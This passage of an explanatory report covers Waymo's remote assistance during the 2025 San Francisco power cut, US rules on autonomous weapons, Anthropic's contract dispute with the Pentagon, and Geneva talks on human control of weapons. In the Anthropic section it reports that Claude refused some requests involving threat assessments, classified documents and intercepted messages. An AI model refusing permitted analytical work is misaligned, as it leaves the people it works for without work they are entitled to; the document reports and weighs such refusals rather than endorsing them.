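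A taxi driver also wipes the seats, charges or refuels the car and moves it out of an ambulance's way, though nobody counts these as separate jobs. Without a driver, a depot, a roadside crew, a call centre and sometimes the fire brigade share this work. This may well be cheaper overall, but the ratio of 43 cars per assistant doesn't show how much cheaper.

### The electricity a driving computer uses

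A robotaxi's computer uses far more power than a small drone's, but the car can easily supply it. In 2023 Soumya Sudhakar and colleagues at MIT modelled a world with a billion self-driving cars, each driving for an hour a day with an 840 W computer. The computers would cause about as much greenhouse gas as all the world's data centres did at the time. Companies' real computers may draw more or less than the modelled 840 W.

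Suppose an electric car uses 0.3 kWh per mile for driving. The power it needs rises with speed, while the computer draws the same all the time:

| Average speed | Power for driving | Power for an 840 W computer | Computer's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 4.5 kW | 0.84 kW | 16% |
| 30 mph | 9 kW | 0.84 kW | 9% |
| 65 mph | 19.5 kW | 0.84 kW | 4% |

(A real car uses more per mile on a freeway because of air resistance, so the last share would be smaller still.)

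Waymo's mileage works out to about 190 miles a day per car, or nearly 13 hours of driving at 15 mph. Driving that far would take 57 kWh, and the computer would use another 11 kWh. A large car battery holds 80 to 100 kWh, so one full charge a day could cover both. The computer adds to the electricity bill and charging time, but the company doesn't have to move decisions from the car to a person to save power.

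Like a ground robot, a car uses little power while it waits for advice. An 85 kWh battery would last about four days if it powered only an 840 W computer. A robotaxi waiting for an answer is much more likely to block traffic than to run out of power.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, though, a car asked a remote assistant to confirm that it could go and waited for the answer.

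Waymo (2026) described what happened next in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, a state regulator. The first traffic signals failed around noon, and the cars managed well for some hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.

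Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that met the regulator's definition of a stoppage. In more than 96% of these, the car eventually drove on, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. Some accounts, including KQED's and one from SFCTA, the county's transport authority, appear to confuse stops with cars when they describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo says ordinary congestion caused some of the stops.

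Even so, at least three Waymos got in the way of emergency services, according to SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold.

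This is a *correlated failure*, in which one cause makes many machines need help at the same time. Staffing calculations usually assume that requests arrive independently, so most cars are fine while one is stuck. A power cut breaks that assumption, as does a jammer that cuts off several drones at once. Suppose a team can answer 1,000 requests an hour. If 1,100 arrive in an hour, 100 cars are still waiting at the end of it, and the last of them waits six minutes. If 2,000 arrive, the last one waits an hour. Waiting cars also add to traffic, which can produce more requests.

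It isn't clear that Waymo had too few people. The company says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If every crossing had needed a 20-second answer, the work would have taken about 39 hours, which six or seven people could have done in the six hours before the suspension. Waymo had about 70 on duty in February. But most of the requests may have come in the last hour, or each may have taken minutes because police and pedestrians were filling the junctions. Cars may also have asked repeatedly, few assistants may have had the right certification, or fewer may have been on duty in December than in February. At a city hearing in March, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars.

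Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked more like an "operational management failure" than a fault in the cars' software. That fits the timeline, because Waymo kept carrying passengers for almost an hour after the requests surged. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and takes cars out of service if necessary. Such a rule could have shortened the backlog in San Francisco, though by 5 p.m. hundreds of cars may already have been on the streets and would still have had to return.

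### Fewer requests instead of more people

Waymo's main remedy was to stop its cars from requesting confirmation from remote staff at dark traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these confirmations in its early days "out of an abundance of caution". It can now mark a whole region as blacked out. Cars at dark lights then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, says in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). The company also added an alarm for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and told the city that it had improved staffing for major incidents.

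Waymo therefore required the confirmations largely by choice. The software could already handle most dark junctions, but the company had wanted a second opinion. Having a person mark a whole region as blacked out replaces hundreds of separate approvals with one decision, which removes the queue. It also removes a check at each junction, where a police officer may be directing traffic by hand. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled the cars for a software update in November 2026 because they had trouble with closed freeway lanes and with junctions that people were controlling by hand. Hogan doesn't connect the second problem with the changes Waymo made after the power cut, but a confirmation would be most useful at those junctions.

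The power cut also overloaded the phone line and the roadside crews, which software can't replace as easily. Waymo told KQED that its own crews or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and that emergency workers moved two cars themselves. A fire chief told the hearing that remote staff sometimes can't move a stalled car even when firefighters get through to them. A company could keep extra crews on call, but it would be paying them to wait for an event that may happen once in several years.

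### What the safety record and the regulators say

Waymo reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. This is the company's own comparison, but the distance and the difference are both large. Because remote staff were available throughout, the comparison doesn't establish whether they made the cars safer. Waymo says that remote assistance isn't designed to prevent collisions in real time, which suggests that its main benefit is to get cars moving again. To measure its effect on safety, a company would have to compare similar trips with and without access to help, and publish how often the help changed what the car did.

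Lawmakers are moving towards requiring human staff. From July 2026, a California law requires robotaxi companies to run a phone line on which emergency workers can reach a human within 30 seconds. Zoox's letter mentions state training requirements for its remote staff, and a federal exemption for its cars that allows remote guidance if the company meets training and reporting requirements. There are currently no federal standards for remote assistance, but the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey has announced a bill that would set standards for remote workers' location and qualifications, the maximum delay, and what companies must report.

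Waymo has argued against a fixed response time for its passenger helpline. It told the Utilities Commission that the number of staff it needs will change as cars learn to handle more situations alone. A fixed staffing ratio that suits today's software could indeed waste money in two years, but the company can meet a fixed response time either with more people or with cars that need less help.

Waymo also had an outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audit its remote assistance in 2025. The month before the power cut, Waymo announced that the auditors had spent several days at one site and concluded that the programme followed the industry's best practice. An audit can accurately assess training and procedures without showing how a team will cope when hundreds of cars request help at once.

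*Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". On 5 November, three of the cars had driven into a construction zone. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing the traffic. After the ban, Waymo stopped its freeway rides in every city but continued freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel.

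Waymo had already tried to fix this. It paused freeway service in May after similar incidents, recalled 3,800 cars in June and resumed freeway service in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Waymo says the latest construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions. The department was concerned about road workers, who remain at risk if the cars keep making the same mistake near them, even if the average crash rate is good.

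Assistants who wait for requests can't prevent mistakes like these, because a car that misreads a closed lane as open won't request help. Waymo could instead have people watch the cars continuously. At one person per moving car, that would take about 1,600 people at a time instead of 70, and most would spend their shifts watching a car drive normally.

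## The US directive on autonomy in weapons and the dispute over removing the operator

No outside regulator licenses American weapons. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, sets its own rules on how much its weapons may do without an operator. The main rules are in Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive does not require a human in the loop, although many people, including some senior officials, believe it does. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic insisted on a limit of that kind in its contract with the department, and the dispute went to court.

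### What the directive requires

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has chosen. Many guided missiles are semi-autonomous by this definition, and so is a Ukrainian FPV drone whose software steers the last stretch to a tank that the pilot chose.

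The directive classes a weapon as autonomous even if an operator can watch it and stop it, and calls such a weapon "operator-supervised". A Patriot battery in automatic mode is therefore an autonomous weapon, even with its crew present.

The central rule of the Department of Defense's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is that weapons must be designed to let their commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The US government explained in a 2018 white paper that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. This flexibility lets one policy cover both a ship's gun and a drone, but it also makes it hard to prove that any particular weapon breaks the rule.

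Testing must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, or else stop or request more input. A weapon that has lost its link can't request input, so it has to stop. Its display must make clear which actions the operator must take and which the system will take by itself. Such a display would have been useful in 2003, when a Patriot tactical director ordered launchers to ready status without realising that they would fire on their own. The department must also watch for changes in the software or surroundings that require new tests.

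Critics thought the revision did too little. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the department was serious about having a process, but called the directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) points out that the text grew from 15 pages to 24 without forbidding any autonomous weapon.

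### Which weapons need senior approval

Some autonomous weapons need two extra approvals. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon before formal development. Before the military fields it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition. The deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need, but the department must now tell Congress about any waiver.

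Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review. Neither do operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, bases with people in them, or deployed drones against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they fire at equipment rather than people. Non-lethal weapons that act on equipment without physical force, such as jammers, are also exempt.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whose office at the Pentagon rewrote the directive, gives two examples in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that show where the line falls. The first is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980, recently against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. An operator normally controls it directly but can switch it to an automatic mode when too many threats arrive at once. The second is a future version of the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, drones that fly alongside a piloted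 fighter. Pilots are meant to oversee the first generation's use of force, but Horowitz imagines a second generation that finds and attacks enemy bombers on its own.

| Question | Phalanx in automatic mode | Drone aircraft hunting bombers |
|---|---|---|
| Does it select and engage targets itself? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it a supervised defence of a crewed ship or base? | Yes | No |
| Does it need senior approval? | No | Yes, before development and before fielding |

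Small changes to these weapons would alter whether they need senior review. If the drone aircraft fired only at bombers that a pilot had picked, it would be semi-autonomous and need no senior review. If engineers later retrained an approved version to attack trucks, it would need both approvals again. A sentry gun that shoots at people would also need them, even if it guarded a base, because the exemption covers only weapons that target equipment.

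The directive doesn't apply to mines. Hammerhead, the US Navy's planned mine that releases a torpedo when its sensors detect a submarine, would presumably be exempt. A robot submarine that carried the same torpedo and sensors but searched for targets would need senior approval.

The exemption for defensive weapons seems to cover the Patriot also, even though it shot down friendly aircraft. Horowitz argues that the normal reviews are sufficient for such weapons, which have existed for decades. That argument is hard to reconcile with the Patriot's known fault, which nobody fixed before 2003. A senior official with the power to refuse approval might have insisted on a fix.

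### Three myths about the directive

Horowitz wrote his article because he thought misreadings of the directive were slowing the military down. The directive doesn't ban any autonomous weapons, though people have misread it as banning some or all of them. Like any other weapon, an autonomous weapon would fail the legal review if the military couldn't use it lawfully.

Engineers can build and test a prototype that selects its own targets without any senior official's approval. The directive's extra review begins only when the weapon is about to enter formal development, so the belief that the directive regulates research is mistaken.

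Horowitz thinks the most harmful myth is that a human must be in the loop. Those words don't appear in the directive, and he says his colleagues left them out on purpose. Human judgment can come before the weapon selects its target. He describes a missile that a pilot launches where communications don't work. The missile looks for a target with image-recognition software, and nobody can overrule it. A commander has authorised the use of force and the pilot has decided to launch, so humans have exercised judgment even though nobody approved the final target. Horowitz compares this with the radar-guided missiles that pilots already fire.

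Horowitz would drop the terms "in", "on" and "out of" the loop because he thinks they imply a degree of supervision that even ordinary guided weapons don't have. He reports that the US government opposes, for the same reason, the phrase "meaningful human control", which campaigners want in a treaty.

He is right about the text, but the missile comparison works less well for weapons that stay out longer. A pilot who fires a missile has a fair idea of what will be in front of it for the next minute, while a commander who sends out a drone aircraft for five hours knows much less about what it will meet. In both cases a person has made an informed decision before the use of force, and the directive does not limit how long before.

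In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government committed itself to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This commitment is separate from the directive and does not cover a drone with a conventional bomb.

A Pentagon official added to the confusion in 2026 by saying that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This may accurately describe how the department uses AI, but the directive contains no such rule. A Phalanx in automatic mode does select and strike targets, although its designers wouldn't have called its 1980 software AI.

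### What changed in 2026

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to update it and called for yearly reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, but no new version appears to have become public by late November, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the policy.

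The memorandum hints at what an update might contain. It requires all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A strict reading would rule out Horowitz's missile, since nobody can correct it after launch. A looser reading would allow the missile if the military could correct its software between missions. The looser reading seems more likely, because the memorandum's main aim is to speed up the use of AI.

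The military's targeting doctrine has already moved further. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision that the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it. The new text describes a future shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". It says the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems", but also says that relying on AI alone would raise serious moral and legal problems. These statements are a forecast in a chapter about the future and don't authorise any weapon.

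According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate panel had approved its own rules by July. The panel's approval doesn't make them law, but existing law already requires the department to explain any change to the directive within 30 days.

### The case for removing the operator

The military case for removing the operator is strongest when there are only seconds to respond. If a ship's gun can hit missiles within 1.5 km, and they fly at 300 metres a second, each missile is in range for five seconds. An operator who needs three seconds to approve each shot can approve only one in that time, so if two missiles arrive together, the second gets through.

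This is a very good argument for automatic defence, and the US Navy accepted it in 1980. It's much weaker for attack, because the attacker usually chooses the moment. Some targets appear only briefly, such as a missile launcher that will drive away in ten minutes, but that is plenty of time for someone to look at a picture and decide. If the decision takes too long, the cause is more likely to be the communications link or the number of officers who have to agree.

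Another reason for removing the operator is the number of machines the military wants to use. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that on 30 September 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply the forces with drones and robots, saying "we need both quality and quantity". If each operator can manage five drones, flying a thousand at once requires 200 operators.

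But most of that work is flying and replanning, which software can take over without choosing any targets. Suppose each drone finds one target an hour and a person takes 30 seconds to approve it. A thousand drones would then create a little over eight hours of approval work every hour, enough to keep twelve people busy just under 70% of the time. The number of drones only becomes a strong argument for removing the operator if they attack together. If all thousand found their targets within the same five minutes, approving them in that time would take 100 people working without a pause.

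The case for removing the operator is hardest to rebut where communications fail. Horowitz expects that a war in the Pacific would leave American forces without reliable communications. In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey, who runs an American AI association, concludes that the requirement for a human to approve each attack is "effectively dead". He argues that approval requires a link to the weapon, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three.

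Carey's claim goes too far for Ukraine, where pilots still choose most targets before the link fails, and he accepts that fibre-optic cables work. But he has a point about moving targets far behind the jammers. An army that won't let software choose targets may have to leave those alone. Commanders understandably dislike that idea, because it could mean losing a battle.

A country short of soldiers, such as Ukraine, has another reason to want autonomy, but removing the person who approves the target would only slightly reduce the number of people each drone requires.

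Some supporters also expect machines to make better decisions than people. In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor, and Carolyn Sharp, a law student, summarise the argument that software can process more information, doesn't tire and has no emotions, and that on one reading the law of war requires competent analysis but doesn't require a human to do it. Whether software is more accurate than a person depends on the task, and an average test score can hide a single situation in which it performs very badly.

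### The case for keeping one

Misidentification is a bigger problem for a weapon than for most software because nobody can undo a strike. Testing can reduce the risk, but it takes many tests to establish that an error is rare. If a weapon makes no mistakes in n independent trials, its true error rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that it mistakes a bus for a rocket launcher less than once in 1,000 times would take about 3,000 trials without an error. Even then, the result only applies to buses and weather like those in the trials. An enemy will try to create conditions that the testers didn't think of, and a major software update can mean repeating the tests.

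The best reply is to use autonomous weapons where there is little to confuse them. As a rule of thumb, Horowitz says autonomy is easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield. He thinks software can more plausibly learn to recognise enemy ships or planes than to decide whether a person is a combatant, and he considers a tank that fights alone one of the hardest cases. His argument is convincing for warships in an empty sea, but it doesn't support using autonomous weapons in cities, where a lot of modern fighting happens.

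People also make mistakes, and an American pilot fired at a friendly Patriot radar in 2003. But copies of the same software can all make the same mistake at once. An update that makes a thousand drones misread friendly markings endangers every vehicle in the unit, rather than the one vehicle a pilot might misidentify, and drones without communications links can't receive a correction. Maps of friendly positions can help, but they become outdated when the vehicles move.

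People worry about escalation even when the software hits the intended target. Jensen and Sharp recall the Soviet officer who, during the Cold War, declined to report a false warning of a nuclear strike although the computer rated its data as highly reliable. The officer used information that the computer didn't have, and may have prevented a nuclear war.

That is a single case, and it involved nuclear weapons, which the American commitment already covers. A similar accident could happen on a smaller scale if two countries' armed drone boats patrolled the same strait. One boat might fire at a false detection, the other side's boats would return fire, and the governments would learn of the fight after it had started. A navy could avoid this by requiring approval in peacetime and allowing autonomy only once a war has begun. But in a crisis just before a war, when approval would still be required,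 commanders most fear losing their ships while they wait for it.

Jensen and Sharp expect armies to field fully autonomous weapons anyway, and want people to be able to "reenter" the loop when something looks wrong. They know that operators tend to defer to machines, so they want commanders to encourage intervention. They would also hold people responsible for unjustified interventions that made things worse. These aims conflict, because an operator who may be punished for overruling a machine with a good record will usually leave it alone.

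### Letting commanders choose the level of autonomy

Carey proposes moving the human decision away from each attack. Commanders already do something like this on American warships with Aegis, a system that links a ship's radars and missiles. The captain chooses in advance from a set of programs that give Aegis more or less freedom against different threats, rather than approving every interception.

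A program that suits a slow ship may not suit a fast drone, which can fly over a village, a friendly platoon and an empty field within minutes. Changing the program by radio would require the link whose absence made autonomy necessary. Carey's answer is to load a map before launch. It would work as follows:

1. Testers give each weapon a rating for each kind of target and mode of operation.
2. Commanders divide the battlefield into cells and classify the risk in each one.
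3. Each cell gets a maximum level of autonomy for a set period.
4. The drone changes its own mode when it crosses into another cell or when the period ends.

The drone might attack any tank it finds in the empty field between noon and two o'clock, but it might need a much higher rating, or a person's approval, to attack in a cell with a hospital. After two o'clock it would fall back to its most restrictive mode until someone loaded a new map. If an attack went wrong, investigators could look up who had classified the cell and when.

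The proposal has precedents. Armies already designate "kill boxes", where they allow attacks for a limited time, and areas where nobody may fire. The proposal also fits the directive's requirement that weapons stay within an intended time and area. A drone without satellite navigation will gradually lose track of its position, but engineers can estimate the error and keep the drone away from cells where the error would matter.

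The size of the cells is a serious problem. A strip of front 50 km long and 20 km deep contains 4,000 cells if each is 500 metres across. If every classification expires after six hours, commanders have to make 16,000 decisions a day, which takes about 89 hours at 20 seconds each. Cells 5 km across would cut the number of cells to 40, but many would contain a village, so the drone would need approval almost everywhere.

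Carey expects AI to draft the maps eventually, with people making the final decision. He also criticises operators who approve machine-generated targets in seconds, which he calls laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature. A commander who signed thousands of machine-drafted cells a day would be doing the same. The proposal is better suited to large areas that change slowly, such as open sea or a minefield, than to the edge of a town that people are fleeing.

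### Overseeing a model that nobody fully understands

A commander who picks a level of autonomy relies on the weapon's rating and may not know how the software recognises a target. Large neural networks make this worse, because even their designers often can't explain a particular output. An overseer who sees only "tank, 94%" has little basis for accepting or rejecting it. The directive calls for technology that is transparent to, and explainable by, the relevant personnel, a requirement that is hard to meet with modern AI models.

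One reply is that soldiers have always used equipment they couldn't explain. A pilot needs to know when a missile works and when it doesn't, but doesn't need to understand its electronics. This reply is fair for a missile with a few well-known weaknesses, but a large model's weaknesses are harder to list and can change with an update.

Independent information probably matters more than an explanation. An operator with clear video of the vehicle can see that it's a tractor without knowing anything about neural networks. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no such second source. An officer who gets a list of names a model compiled from thousands of intercepted messages doesn't have one either, unless there is time to read the messages.

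### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The reliability of large AI models was central to Anthropic's dispute with the department. Anthropic makes Claude, a family of general-purpose AI models. According to Anthropic's court petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. That September the department insisted on access for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

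Anthropic argued that today's most advanced AI models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets without human involvement. An attack drone that recognises tanks uses a small, fast detector, and a general-purpose model would be too slow and heavy for that task. Anthropic's model, Claude, would more plausibly run on a server, where it might read intelligence reports, choose targets and assign weapons to them. Press accounts of the dispute mention no tests of Claude in that role, and such tests would be the best evidence for or against Anthropic's claim.

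Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI determining targets but says people need confidence that it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

The department objected to a supplier having the final say. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a conservative commentary, sets out the department's argument that commanders couldn't be certain the model would do a lawful task when they needed it. The court record includes cases in which Claude refused requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Those refusals are a reasonable cause for concern about the product, but they have little to do with autonomous weapons, since all of these tasks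 involve reading and analysis.

Either side could cite the directive. If Anthropic is right about reliability, a weapon that relied on Claude to pick targets should fail the department's tests, so the contract term would forbid only what the directive already prevents. The department could ask why a company needs to forbid it too, especially when the models may improve. Anthropic could reply that officials can rewrite the directive or waive the senior review it requires, but can't do the same with a contract. The president ordered a rewrite of the directive three months after the department blacklisted the company.

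The dispute became public in February 2026, when Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude. On 4 March, Hegseth sent Anthropic two notices designating it a supply chain risk, each under a different law. Contractors must now certify that they don't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, though they can use it elsewhere, according to Thubron's *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*. Anthropic is reportedly the first American company to be designated a supply chain risk. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025.

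Trump's June memorandum extended the policy to other suppliers. It orders national security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies, including one that no company may be able to block the use of an AI system the military depends on. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, note that many see this as a response to the Anthropic case.

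Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, and the results conflict. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" for the company's criticism of the government (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The law behind that designation mainly concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system, and Lin found no reason to believe that Anthropic would.

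The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The law in that case is broader, and the majority held that it depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would use the restrictions it builds into Claude to block work the department considered necessary.

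In her dissent, quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk. Her point seems important for any supplier that wants to keep a human in the loop. A hidden switch that disables a weapon is dangerous because the army doesn't know about it, but an army can read the restrictions in a contract and buy a different product.

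Both courts ruled on what the government may do to a company that says its model isn't reliable enough to choose targets. Neither decided whether Claude, or any other model, is reliable enough to do so.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The prediction is bold because full courts grant very few of these requests. In the meantime the department can keep removing Claude from its systems, while other federal agencies remain free to use it.

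## The Geneva talks on human control of weapons

The US directive binds only American forces. States have met in Geneva since 2014 to discuss common rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty has 128 member states, and its protocols ban or restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In September 2026 an expert group under the convention agreed that autonomous weapons need "control and human judgment" to comply with the law of war. In November the member states gave experts two more years to write an instrument, but left open whether it would be legally binding.

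### Consensus and "meaningful human control"

The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 member states can block a proposal by objecting. In *UN* (2025), Human Rights Watch accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of repeatedly using this rule to block treaty negotiations. The UN General Assembly decides by vote instead. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, but such resolutions don't oblige anyone to change a weapon.

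One advantage of the consensus rule is that any measure that passes has the consent of the countries that build these weapons. Singapore's delegate argued at a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that a treaty without those countries would hardly be effective, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

The phrase "meaningful human control" came from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision that requires states to review new weapons. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for a UN research institute, explains that the phrase was influential because it concerns control over the critical decisions to use force. The phrase did not settle how much control is enough or what legal rules would follow.

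In *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), the group Article 36 shares the Red Cross's objection that sensor processing, not the user, determines the exact target, time and place of an attack. A user who wants to control the result must either do so indirectly, by limiting what the sensors can respond to, or stay in contact and be ready to intervene.

### Three forms of control, and a drone that loses its link

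Puscas describes three forms of control that delegates have discussed. These come from a 2020 report by the Red Cross and a Swedish peace institute. People can limit the weapon itself, limit where and when it is used, or supervise it during use.

Suppose an army sends a drone to look for artillery in a 2 km by 2 km area. The drone may search for 20 minutes, and an operator watches its video until a jammer cuts the link.

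| Form of control | Example | After the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the weapon | It may attack only artillery guns, and only once | Still work, if the software recognises guns correctly |
| Limits on where and when | It must stay in the square and stop after 20 minutes | The time limit works, but the area limit needs an accurate position |
| Human action during use | The operator can call off the attack | Stops working |

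The time limit is the most dependable because it needs only a clock. The area limit is less dependable because a jammer that cuts the control link may also block satellite navigation. If the drone flies at 15 metres a second and its position estimate drifts by 2% of the distance travelled, the estimate could be 360 metres off after 20 minutes. To keep the drone inside the square, the commander would have to draw the boundary 360 metres further in on every side, which leaves only 41% of the area to search.

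Even a perfect boundary doesn't stop other people from entering the square. A bus at 40 km/h covers 13 km in 20 minutes, so it could drive in from a town that looked safely distant at launch. An operator with working video might see the bus beside the gun and call off the attack. Without an operator, the drone would need software to detect the bus and a rule for calling off the attack.

The army could also program the drone to break off as soon as it loses contact. Treating a lost link as a veto would preserve the operator's power to refuse, but it would also let the enemy stop every such drone with a jammer.

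So it matters whether human control has to continue during the attack. In 2025 the expert group's chair asked delegates whether people could exercise control more indirectly, before the weapon selects its target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The answer the next year was largely yes. Italy's delegate said the agreed elements recognise control that people exercise "directly or indirectly".

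### What the experts agreed in September

The group's task was to write "elements of an instrument", which could form the basis of a treaty or of something weaker. It had 30 days of formal meetings over three years. On the last day, 4 September, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed to "stop the clock", and delegates reached agreement in the early hours of the 5th.

The negotiators first had to define the weapons. According to InfoCom, a Greek news site, the agreed definition covers one or more weapons that can together identify, select and engage a target with force, without human intervention. In a United Nations transcript from the final day, the chair explains that whether a weapon counts depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. On that reading, a Patriot battery would count even while its crew kept it in semi-automatic mode. A government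 therefore can't exempt a weapon by promising that its operators normally approve each shot, but the definition also covers defences that navies and armies have used for decades.

As in the US directive, weapons that attack only a "specific group of targets" chosen by people don't count as autonomous. If an officer sees six tanks on a road and sends drones to destroy those six, the drones aren't autonomous under this definition, but they would be if the officer sent them to destroy any tanks they found in a valley.

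A member of the South Korean peace group Peacemomo described the argument over this wording in OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*. The Red Cross and several states, including Pakistan, Brazil and Austria, wanted "group of specific targets" instead. They feared that a government might treat everyone who matches a profile as a specific group. The article's example is people who wear khaki shirts and rucksacks and carry something long, which would include a farmer with a hoe.

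The article's conclusion that the final wording leaves the way open for indiscriminate killing seems too strong. The chair stated on record that the exception does not cover a class of targets from which the weapon itself picks what to attack. Shooting the farmer would also be just as unlawful with a weapon outside the definition. But the chair's explanation is not part of the agreed wording, and governments may later interpret that wording differently. The drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia is a hard case, because people chose the station and the software apparently selected which object there to hit.

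Delegates also disagreed about the word order in "human judgement and control", the phrase used in earlier drafts. The United States, supported by Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea, wanted control to come first. Egypt objected that a state might then claim to comply by fitting a safety device, with nobody exercising judgment. Control ended up first, but Ireland and Norway secured an extra sentence that probably matters more than the word order. It requires people to judge what measures the law of war calls for, however they exercise control, and "to implement such measures in practice". For a drone, those measures might include a smaller search area or a way to stop it when civilians appear.

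None of this requires a person to approve each attack. Before the adoption, Türkiye said that it did not read the text as requiring constant direct human control, and that weapons could perform functions within limits a person had authorised beforehand. The artillery-hunting drone could therefore comply after losing its link if its limits were tight enough, but the people who set those limits decide how tight they need to be.

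The elements also include measures to reduce risk, measures on accountability, and a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and likely effects in different circumstances. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that, under pressure from states including Russia and the United States, all references to ethics, to design and development, and to weapons being predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable were removed from the final version. The requirement to understand likely effects keeps some of the idea of predictability. The loss of traceability, the ability to reconstruct afterwards what a weapon did and why, is more serious because investigators depend on it.

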